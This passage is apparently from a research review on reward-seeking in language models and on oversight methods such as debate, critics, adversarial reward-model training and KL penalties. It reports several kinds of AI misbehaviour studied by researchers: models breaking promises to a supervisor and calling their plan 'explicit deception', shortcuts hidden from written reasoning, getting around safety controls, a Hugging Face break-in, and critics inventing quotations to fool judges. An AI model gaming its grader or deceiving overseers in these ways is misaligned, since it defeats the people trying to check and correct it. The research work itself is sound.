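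The opposing preference is necessary because a model might otherwise adopt the grader's style after inferring that users want it too. A similar inference spoiled an earlier version of the test. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, so it adopted the style.

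The full experiment compared every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, using 36 trained copies for each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks but uncertain on others.

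A second experiment tested honesty. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Belief: grader rewards finishing the task | Belief: grader rewards honesty |
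|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any documents. It was no more dishonest when it believed that the grader wanted the task finished, but it almost never lied when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. The same pattern appeared in another test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports.

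In a transcript that the researchers picked as an illustration, the late model recalled that the leadership treats any broken promise as a serious failure. It then reasoned that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass, and called its own plan "explicit deception". It deceived the supervisor but gave the grader what it believed the grader rewards. These experiments therefore show a policy that aims at its grader, but not one that finds errors in the grader's judgment.

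### How reliable the measurement is

The researchers tested their method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

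They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. For the choice between two ways of building a list, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the training seems to have taught them, especially gpt-oss-120b, something more general about graders.

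In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the main result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but the effect did not appear. The reason is hard to determine. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and they warned that finding no effect in a new model might only mean that the set-up was poor.

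Still, the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, without the safety training that a released model receives. The published measurements don't yet establish the much broader claim by Meinke, who supervised the study, that models now fairly consistently turn out to be reward-seekers.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A habit can spread in training even if the grader doesn't score it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that tended to accompany good actions still became more common, but only if some actions showed it at the start. Reasoning about the grader could spread in the same way if it occurs occasionally and tends to accompany higher scores.

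*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses these two quantities, how common a behaviour is at the start and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives, to predict which misbehaviours reinforcement learning will amplify. In the simplest equation of this kind,

L(t) = L(0) + cgt

L is the logarithm of the ratio of outputs that show the behaviour to outputs that don't, g is the behaviour's advantage in reward, t is the amount of training and c is a constant. By this equation, being rare at the start offers little protection, because a behaviour that starts in 1 output in 10,000 takes only about twice as long to reach half of all outputs as one that starts in 1 in 100 with the same advantage.

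Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, sets out a framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies, such as reward-seeking, that work across environments (sets of tasks, each with its own scoring method).

Suppose training lasts 1,000 steps (all numbers here are invented). Each environment has a local trick that at first appears in 1 answer for every 100 ordinary ones, and this ratio doubles with every 50 steps spent in that environment. Reasoning about the grader at first appears in 1 answer for every 1,000 ordinary ones. Its ratio doubles only every 100 steps, but steps in all environments count toward the doubling.

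| Number of environments | Steps in each | Answers using a local trick, per ordinary answer | Answers that reason about the grader, per ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | about 10,000 | about 1 |
| 100 | 10 | about 0.01 | about 1 |

With a single environment, almost all answers end up using a trick specific to that environment. With 100 environments, no such trick has time to become common, and about half of all answers involve reasoning about the grader.

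An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives a similar result. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to become dominant, but with enough environments it can do so from almost any starting level. This assumes that reasoning about the grader improves scores on average, and that it carries over to new environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. The author says that these dynamics may be unrealistic and that nobody should take the details too seriously.

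Commenters on the toy model pointed out that arithmetic and abstract reasoning, like reward-seeking, are useful in many environments. More varied training should therefore also favour sound general skills, and the prediction doesn't specify how much of the gain goes to reward-seeking. One commenter added that if reasoning about the grader only works when a model is also skilled at the task, the model may do better to improve that skill.

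*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that the exploits its models learned could transfer to other tasks in limited ways, and could pass from one model to others trained on its outputs. However, an exploit can transfer without involving any concept of a grader.

### A penalty that made shortcuts less visible

In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have mistaken the drop for a success.

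Training can produce this without any plan by the model, even though it looks like deliberate concealment. If two answers take the same shortcut and only one mentions it, the penalty lowers that answer's score, so answers that don't mention the shortcut become more common. Google cites the accident to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic similarly never used its internal detectors' scores as a direct training signal.

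The accident also limits what a model's written reasoning can prove. Open discussion of the grader is evidence of reward-seeking, but its absence may only mean that training has discouraged the model from writing about it. Google reports that Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

### Shortcuts or hidden goals

Anthropic doesn't interpret the incidents in its cards as signs of hidden goals. According to *Section 4a*, it was "fairly confident" that the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview came from attempts to complete users' tasks by unwanted means. In a later card, Anthropic gives the same explanation for Claude Mythos 5.1, which got around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception.

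There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that hidden goals are common. A scheming model seeks approval only as a means to its own long-term goal, so it has to keep track of whether approval still serves that goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that this extra reasoning may gradually disappear if it is never useful in training, leaving a model that seeks whatever training favours.

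But the model might be aiming at the score rather than at the user's task or a hidden goal. The deliberately worse solution is hard to explain as an attempt to help the user, because the accurate one would have helped more. It makes more sense as an attempt to satisfy whoever might check the work. That aim requires no long-term plan, but it can still lead a model to deceive people.

Good behaviour in tests doesn't rule out reward-seeking, since a competent reward-seeker also behaves well when it expects a grader. *Section 4a* reports signs, in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural audit, that Mythos Preview privately considered it might be in a test. Anthropic also tested the model for 24 hours before wider internal use, but missed the most concerning behaviour, which only later monitoring revealed.

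Meinke argues that reward-seeking has already led to serious misbehaviour outside training. In one incident, models hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that particular action, so Meinke attributes it to a general pursuit of high scores. A strong habit of finishing tasks by any means would explain the break-in equally well. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving copies of such a model opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards and seeing whether only one of them still breaks in.

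## Splitting a question so that no judge meets the whole attack

An attack can work only on an overseer that reads it. In 2016, Christiano proposed security amplification, in which many copies of a judge would each handle a small piece of the question so that no single copy reads the whole of a dangerous input.

Christiano planned to repeat the splitting in a loop, as in iterated amplification. Each new model should inherit fewer human weaknesses than the last, until the judge is secure enough to guide a very powerful search. He warned that this wouldn't by itself protect an overseer from the model it is training, because every round needs an overseer that already understands what the new model is doing. Many of the recorded attacks arose during training, so the plan would have left part of the problem unsolved even if it had fully succeeded.

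### Why the pieces should be safer

The argument uses Christiano's measure of complexity, k(Q) = −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the chance that a harmless way of sampling questions produces the question Q.

1. Let kₐ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person.
2. Some questions are too simple to split any further. Let k₀ be the highest complexity among them.
3. Suppose that k₀ is lower than kₐ. None of the unsplittable questions is then an attack.
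4. The group splits any question with a complexity of kₐ or more until every piece is below kₐ, so no member ever meets an attack.
5. An attack on the group must therefore be more complex than kₐ. A group made up of such groups is harder still to attack, and after enough rounds nobody could find an attack in practice.

The fourth step needs every piece to be less complex than the question it came from. That isn't obvious, since a piece of a very strange question may be just as strange. Christiano's answer depends on how the sampling works. Half the time, the process draws a random question and then picks one of the N subquestions that come up in answering it. If several questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on all lead to the same subquestion Q′, then

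µ(Q′) > (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

For example, someone might ask for an event's date to find out whether it helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Both questions add to the probability that the subquestion about the date is asked.

With 16 subquestions per question, the divisor is 32, or 2⁵. A subquestion that could have come from any of 32 equally likely questions is therefore more probable than each of them, and so less complex. It must leave out about 5 bits of information about the original question, so anyone who sees only the subquestion has 32 equally good guesses.

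Suppose the original questions each have a complexity of 40 bits. If 128 of them lead to the same subquestion, its complexity is below 38 bits. If only 8 do, the formula guarantees only that it is below 42 bits, so the subquestion may be no safer than the original, as when it repeats most of the original.

### What each judge would read

Christiano called the splitting procedure meta-execution and tried it on the three weaknesses he had imagined: a magic phrase, an unreasonably compelling argument and a broken intuition.

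Meta-execution can split the phrase "not playing solitaire" among copies of the agent that fails when it reads the whole phrase. One copy reads only the word "playing" and answers questions about it, and other copies do the same for the other words. Another copy handles a message such as "the assertion that [x] has property [y]", where the brackets stand for copies it can consult. Together, the copies can work out the meaning without any of them reading, or even imagining, the three words in a row.

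An attacker might still lead the copies to write the phrase themselves, so the copies would vary their wording at random. Christiano thought that steering them to one unusual phrase despite this would be quite a bit harder than sending it directly. The early rounds could split a long message into sentences and leave the words to later rounds, so the procedure need not be as slow as it sounds.

Hiding individual words is useless against a compelling argument. The copies would instead ask whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b], without taking in the whole argument at once. Christiano believed that people can judge arguments at least slightly more abstractly than by gut feeling, and that they judge more accurately when they do. But no amount of splitting would protect the group from the case he found hardest, a false argument that stays convincing at every level of review.

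A broken intuition can't be split, so other members of the group can only check it from outside, for instance by varying the question.

People can play the copies, so Christiano thought that experiments could soon test much of this. He had spent part of a summer trying out the procedure and came away more optimistic. But he expected that even if the procedure worked, it would be hard to tell whether it had made anyone more secure.

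### Safe parts that compute something unsafe

The argument also assumes that a group behaves well if all its members do, but splitting may make the whole group easier to attack even if it makes each copy safer. A commenter on Christiano's wider proposals pointed out that a group flexible enough to answer general questions can probably run any computer program. An input could contain a harmful program, which the copies would carry out one harmless step at a time. Attackers already do something similar to ordinary software by chaining together harmless fragments of its own code. The commenter also credited William Saunders with the point that copies seeing only fragments are less able to recognise a malicious input.

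Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, made a broader objection. He imagined many good people operating a computer by hand, each changing one symbol at a time according to a rule. None of them would understand the program, so their goodness would not affect what it did. He called Christiano's scheme a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules for answering in Chinese without understanding the language.

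As a test case, Yudkowsky asked whether a group of people who each work for one day and start out knowing only arithmetic could invent an advanced method for training neural networks. If they did, he expected that the understanding would belong to the system as a whole, and that no member could check what the method was for.

Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. But he thought that bad behaviour has to come from some particular optimisation pressure, and that the task was to combine the copies without adding any. That could easily go wrong. In his own example, one copy asks what the user wants, another asks which action would best achieve it, and together they start a powerful search that neither chose. Christiano thought the underlying disagreement was about how far thinking can be split into parts, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks. He still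 needs a reason to expect that his group of copies wouldn't go wrong, though the objection doesn't show that every such group does.

### What people lose when they split a task

Wei Dai gave translation as an example of a task that resists splitting. People who have learned French from thousands of examples can translate a sentence, but they can't explain every choice. If no copy may see the whole sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough rounds, the group may know no French and be able to suggest only consulting a dictionary.

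Christiano accepted this loss. He hoped that even an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion most common questions, could develop any ability if enough copies worked together. It could then relearn French from outside evidence. Dai replied that the scheme could be safe if it split tasks finely, or match the best rival systems if it didn't, but apparently not both. Christiano answered that learning safely from human experts is a separate problem, which any AI system would face. Dividing the research this way may be fair, but it doesn't help developers who have to choose between a secure judge and a capable one.

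Christiano later added a note to the 2016 proposal, saying that he still found the basic approach plausible but that it was now clear meta-execution couldn't work on its own. Later, Dai searched the discussion site LessWrong for either "security amplification" or "meta-execution" and found only one passing mention in three years. Dai asked whether people now thought the problem unimportant or too hard. One person replied with the same objection as Yudkowsky, that a bureaucracy of well-behaved agents wouldn't necessarily behave well.

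### Debate, where an opponent chooses the piece

The idea of splitting a question carries over to debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers, and a judge decides which one wins. In the recursive version, one debater splits its claim into subclaims, and the opponent picks one to dispute. They continue until they reach a claim the judge can easily check.

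*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program. An opponent says that one function returns a wrong value. The AI traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a single step, which relies on an outside library. In the end they disagree only about which version of the library is installed, which a person can look up without understanding the program.

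Debate takes far less human effort than having copies of a judge answer every subquestion. If a claim splits into 10 parts at each of 5 levels, it has 100,000 smallest pieces, and the judge checks only one of them. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the effort of oversight by how many bits of the transcript a judge must inspect, and finds that debate requires very few.

Debate is also a more direct answer to the compelling argument. The judge needn't find the flaw alone, because an opponent as clever as the argument's author stands to gain by pointing it out. This works only if exposing a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. A commenter objected that this assumes a whole class of weaknesses doesn't exist. If a judge has the equivalent of a software bug, reading the attack triggers it before the opponent can reply, so debate offers little protection against a magic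 phrase.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes described another weakness, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater splits an easy question into subclaims that are very hard to check. The opponent knows that at least one must be false but can't find it, and so can't point it out to the judge. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the problem had emerged naturally in experiments.

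One way to avoid it is to require the debater to write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. For the program, that would mean explaining every line in advance, which would lose most of the effort saved. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead changed the opponent's job. In their protocol, a prover called Alice splits the claim into subclaims, and an estimator called Bob only states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it either, she can't show that Bob's doubts are unreasonable, and she loses on average. Bob needs little more computation than Alice.

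The drawback is that some correct arguments lose too. Bob can defeat an argument by casting modest doubt on many subclaims, so Alice can win only with an argument that holds up when the subclaims' probabilities change slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. An earlier version of the paper defined it wrongly, which left an error in the main theorem, and a July 2026 version corrects it.

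*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probabilities with a simpler rule. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob either wins the debate by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or picks a subclaim to pursue.

Suppose Alice's claim is true if a majority of 99 published papers support it. If she says 66 do but the claim is false, she must have misreported at least 17 of those 66, so Bob has at least a 26% chance of finding one by checking a single paper at random. If she says only 50 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper could make it false, and Bob's chance may be as low as 2%. A limit on sensitivity would allow Alice to argue from 66 papers but not from 50.

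Li and colleagues put the sensitivity of the larger majority at about 4, so Bob catches a lie about one time in four. With three levels of splitting, he catches it at least once in 4³, or 64, times. About 190 repeated debates would then catch a false claim with 95% probability, whereas the full tree has 99³, or roughly 970,000, smallest pieces. Under this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for each question, whereas the 2025 protocol guaranteed correct results only on average.

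The same paper proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that it can query but not inspect. The paper also relies on an assumption from earlier theory, that people's judgments of the smallest claims determine what counts as correct, so the proof offers no protection if people's intuition about one of those claims is wrong.

The theory has also proved difficult to put into practice. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play Alice and Bob on questions about long texts. With the smallest model, Bob's accuracy hovered around 60% without a clear upward trend, and Alice hardly changed. In a sample debate, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claim she was supposed to split. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach, and say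 the result doesn't refute the theory. They didn't test whether the protocol resists obfuscation, and models that can't yet split a claim sensibly are a poor test of the protocol's incentives.

### How people judge debates

Early experiments often let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), models argued over questions about science fiction stories. After a debate, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and model judges 76%. Some of the benefit in such experiments probably comes from debaters quoting the hidden text, which is easier than exposing a bad argument. Results have been much less consistent when the judge can see everything.

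In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) removed the hidden text and recruited 507 people as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, which might be right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance.

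The improvement is encouraging, but the final score of 57.6% isn't high. The percentages imply that 92 people judged debates alone in this part of the study, too few to show that this score is better than chance. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% for groups of judges who voted after the debate, with more confident judges' votes given more weight. Discussing the debate with each other didn't make judges more accurate.

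*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, which tested whether rhetoric can sway the judge of a debate. The researchers asked 369 people to read one debate each about who had committed a crime in a detective story. One side's speeches were rewritten to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim that might anchor the reader's opinion. The evidence stayed almost the same, but verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was right. The true shift could plausibly be from 3 to 14 points, and the study was too small to establish an effect for any single trick.

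The experiment didn't test debate at its strongest, though. The researchers left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so nobody answered the new rhetoric or warned the judge about it. They also kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. The result shows that having an opponent doesn't automatically neutralise rhetoric, but it leaves open whether an opponent who could respond would neutralise it.

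### When a critic helps an AI judge

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. The table shows results for models without planted beliefs, alongside the human result.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 72.3% | 47.5% |

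The changes for Gemini and Claude could be due to chance. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could improve their accuracy less, but that doesn't explain why Gemma's accuracy ended up close to what guessing would give.

Tests on panels of judges showed a weakness that Christiano had predicted for copies of one judge. The researchers gave some members of a seven-judge panel a true belief and others a false one, then let them discuss the debate. When all seven judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority adopted it 8.6% of the time. Discussion was more helpful in panels of different models, where judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time and judges in a mistaken minority adopted it 27.8% of the time.

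In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate works. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of five model pairings, adding the critic reduced false positives by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, compared with letting the first model defend its answer unopposed. One critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

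In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judge also checked the answer less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Five pairings can't establish a general rule, but *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by the same team, added mathematics and again found that debate helps once the judge is capable enough, which is a drawback for a method meant to help weak judges.

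### Training a policy against a critic

A critic that helps a judge on ordinary answers might not help once training pushes the policy to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, with a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Without a critic, the policy learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's own, and it did so in about 90% of its answers when training was less than a third complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

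With a critic, which was the same model in a second role, this trick didn't become common. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when a mechanical checker supplied the rewards. Accuracy then stayed near its peak, which is the more useful result because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training and may stop too late.

The critic soon began attacking the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge tended to believe long ones. The researchers fixed this by limiting criticisms to at most 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge by taking away most of its reasoning, the critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the policy had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the policy reply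 offset much of the damage. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

A critic that never trains would avoid that danger, but the evidence conflicts on whether it would be good enough. The research group Arcadia Alignment (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems, then selected harder and harder for the ones that a weaker judge preferred. On programming problems, selection without a critic made the chosen solutions worse, and adding a critic reversed this. Also selecting the most damaging criticisms brought no measurable further gain. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, however, a critic that didn't train alongside the policy did no better than no critic.

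Selection pressure may explain the difference. Arcadia Alignment picked the best of at most 20 solutions, whereas reinforcement learning gives a model many steps to find answers that a fixed critic can't fault. If so, developers would have to train the critic too, and give it the same chance to learn the judge's weaknesses.

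## Hardening the judge and easing the pressure on it

In a debate, the opponent points out flaws while the judge is deciding. Developers can also use an opponent beforehand to find answers that the judge gets wrong, then train the judge on them. Other defences leave the judge unchanged and limit how hard training pushes a model towards answers that the judge rates highly.

### Training a reward model on its own failures

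Zhao and colleagues already knew that their judge accepted empty openers when they repaired it, and they made extra training examples to match. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for unknown weaknesses. In a 2016 paper, Christiano and his co-authors had suggested looking for answers on which a reward model and human raters disagree, but they didn't build such a system, and paying the raters would have been expensive. Bukharin and colleagues used a second reward model instead of raters, and trained a policy to write answers that the target model scored highly and the second model scored poorly.

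They tried this on three leading reward models and had people and two language models check the results. An attack counted as successful if the target model preferred the policy's answer to an alternative but the checker preferred the alternative.

| Target model | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
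| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

When ordinary training against the same models continued well past its best point, its answers fooled those models only 18% to 24% of the time, as judged by people. Each model had a different weakness. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation. The researchers suspect that some of these answers also fooled the language models that checked them, so the low figure of 24% may reflect the checkers' failure rather than the safety of the models under attack.

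To repair the reward model, the researchers added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better and an adversarial one marked as worse, and trained a new model from scratch. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before, but their best quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was to delay reward hacking. The repaired model did no worse on a standard benchmark (84.0% against 83.3%), whereas defences for image classifiers have tended to reduce accuracy. But the process took three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF, and adding many more examples made the policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike.

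The attack stopped working, but this shows only that one kind of attacker failed. As with KataGo, a new kind might still succeed. The method also misses any bad answer that the second reward model doesn't recognise as bad.

Newer work supports the benefit, but these doubts remain. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combined several kinds of adversarial training. Policies trained on the resulting reward models drifted less from their starting point, and an LLM judge preferred their answers. Some of the test requests came from Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which Liu and colleagues' policies had won high scores by fooling the judge, so an LLM judge's preference isn't conclusive.

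Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a detector instead of repairing the reward model. One policy, the hacker, searches for the reward model's errors, while an auditor learns to recognise the hacker's answers from the reward model's internal activity. An auditor trained on one type of task also helped suppress exploits on others. A hacker trained to game programming tasks also became more sycophantic, although it had not been rewarded for flattery.

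### Reward models that vote

Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores. A common rule takes the average and subtracts the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores differ. Suppose three models each give an honest answer 6 points, while a bad answer that exploits a flaw in the first model gets 10, 6 and 5. The bad answer has a higher average, 7, but subtracting its standard deviation of about 2.2 leaves 4.8, so the honest answer wins. If another bad answer exploits a flaw that all three models share and gets 9 from each, the standard deviation is zero, and the bad answer beats the honest one by 3 points.

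Reward models that start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons tend to share flaws. According to Bukharin and colleagues, earlier studies found that several schemes for combining reward models slow reward hacking but don't prevent it. Training makes the problem worse because it moves the policy away from errors the models disagree about and towards errors they share.

Subtracting disagreement from the reward can also do harm. Bukharin and colleagues measured how disagreement between two reward models correlated with true quality, using a third model as the gold score. For answers their attacker wrote, the correlation was −0.70, so strong disagreement was a useful sign of low quality. For ordinary answers it was −0.05, close to zero. A policy penalised for every disagreement therefore loses reward for many answers that have nothing wrong with them. The researchers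 concluded that disagreement is more useful for finding attacks than as part of the reward.

Their attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another, but this is weak evidence for ensembles. The search selected for answers to which a second model gave low scores, so it was bound to find flaws that the models don't share.

### Keeping the judge up to date

A reward model learns from answers that existed before training began, but the policy soon writes answers unlike any of them. Developers can respond by updating the judge as the policy changes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls this co-evolution and describes it as an important way to keep the judge's knowledge relevant. However, judges that learned only from signals the model generated itself often failed to become reliable, so developers still need to collect new preferences from people, an expense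 that reward models were meant to avoid. The judge and the policy may also adapt to each other in a way that creates a new form of reward hacking that is harder to see.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes how the developers guard against reward hacking. Before training, agents search the training environments for exploits, and the developers fix any environment that can be hacked. During training, the developers regularly audit the model's work for new shortcuts. A grader also compares groups of attempts at the same task and sets the reward for any confirmed hack to zero.

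Changing one reward affects the whole group, because training compares each attempt with the group's average. Suppose two of four attempts earn 1 point and two earn 0, but one of the successes turns out to be a hack and loses its point. The average falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The hack goes from 0.5 above average to 0.25 below it, so training now discourages it, while the honest success goes from 0.5 to 0.75 above average.

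Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout the training of both models. That figure excludes any hacks the grader missed, and the correction gives those hacks an advantage because it removes the reward only from hacks the grader catches.

### A deceptive prover and an honest one

In a prover-verifier game, two models write solutions for a smaller model to check. The honest prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the checker accepts, and the deceptive prover for wrong ones that it accepts. The checker then trains on both kinds of solution, and the process repeats. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 on grade-school mathematics, and the checker became harder to fool. People given little time also got better at checking the honest prover's solutions, but worse at catching errors in the deceptive prover's.

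The game requires an answer key, because training the checker depends on knowing which solutions are wrong. As Bukharin and colleagues point out, this limits the game to tasks that can be graded by a rule, and most of what reward models judge can't be. The trained checker is therefore most useful if its skill carries over to problems without an answer key.

### What a proof checker can and can't check

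A proof verifier is the strictest kind of mechanical checker. It tests whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier steps by one of a short list of rules. No rule takes into account a confident tone, an invented reference or a comment addressed to the judge, so none of these can affect the result. An attacker would need a bug in the verifier. Designers usually keep the part that accepts or rejects proofs small so people can examine it closely.

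This security extends only to the statement being proved. Suppose someone wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but a slip in the formal version makes it apply only to numbers that are both even and odd. No such numbers exist, so the statement is trivially true, and the verifier will correctly accept a two-line proof. Somebody still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended one, and that judge can be fooled. If the policy writes both the statement and the proof, training will favour statements that are easy to prove.

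Few tasks can be stated formally enough for a proof verifier to check. No formal statement captures whether an essay is fair or a plan is wise, so a developer who takes rewards only from proof verifiers can't train a model on most of what people use language models for.

### Staying close to the starting model

The most common way to ease the pressure is to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the KL divergence from the starting model. If training finds the best balance between the two, the policy produces each answer with a probability proportional to

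(starting probability) × e^(score / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The formula shows what the penalty can achieve. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the starting model's answers are good and score 2 points more than ordinary ones. One in a million are worthless but exploit a flaw and score 3 points more.

| Penalty strength λ | Ordinary answers | Good answers | Worthless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
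| 1 | 93% | 7% | 0.002% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 98% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | almost none | 31% | 69% |

A strong penalty keeps the exploit rare but prevents most of the improvement, while a weak one lets the exploit dominate. A setting in between works well only because the exploit started out much rarer than good answers. If both had started at 1 in 100, worthless answers would outnumber good ones at every setting, since they score higher. The penalty therefore offers little protection against biases toward features that already appear in ordinary answers, such as confident language or agreement with the user.

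A penalty strong enough to suppress hacking can also remove nearly all the capability gained from training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model learned to exploit its grader, and its hacking rate reached 49.8% under one of the prompts tested. A strong enough penalty suppressed the hacking, but accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's. The paper proposes another method that, in its tests, suppressed hacking and kept the gain in accuracy. The penalty can also fail outright, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiments with non-reasoning judges.

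### Stopping early, or not using rewards

Stopping early can sacrifice little of the gain in quality. Under Gao and colleagues' law for best-of-n sampling, quality follows a parabola as selection moves the answers away from the policy's usual ones. Stopping at half the distance to the peak keeps three quarters of the greatest possible gain, as does going 50% beyond the peak distance. With the values used earlier (α = 1 and β = 0.25), the peak comes at the best of about 150 answers, but the best of 6 gives about three quarters of the gain. A cautious developer who can't locate the peak should therefore choose to stop too soon, since a larger overshoot can lose the whole gain.

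It is hard to know when to stop training, because the proxy score is still rising when quality peaks, and a policy may learn to fool the gold judge too. Early stopping also helps less when an exploit spreads suddenly than when quality declines gradually.

Imitation avoids rewards altogether, but the model's abilities stop at about human level. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a model might still develop goals of its own while learning to imitate and then try to hide them from inspection tools. Imitation also removes the pressure only if nobody uses a judge to choose the examples. If developers have a model write many answers and train on the ones a judge rates highest, selection pressure returns with each round.

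### Turner's case against unfoolable judges

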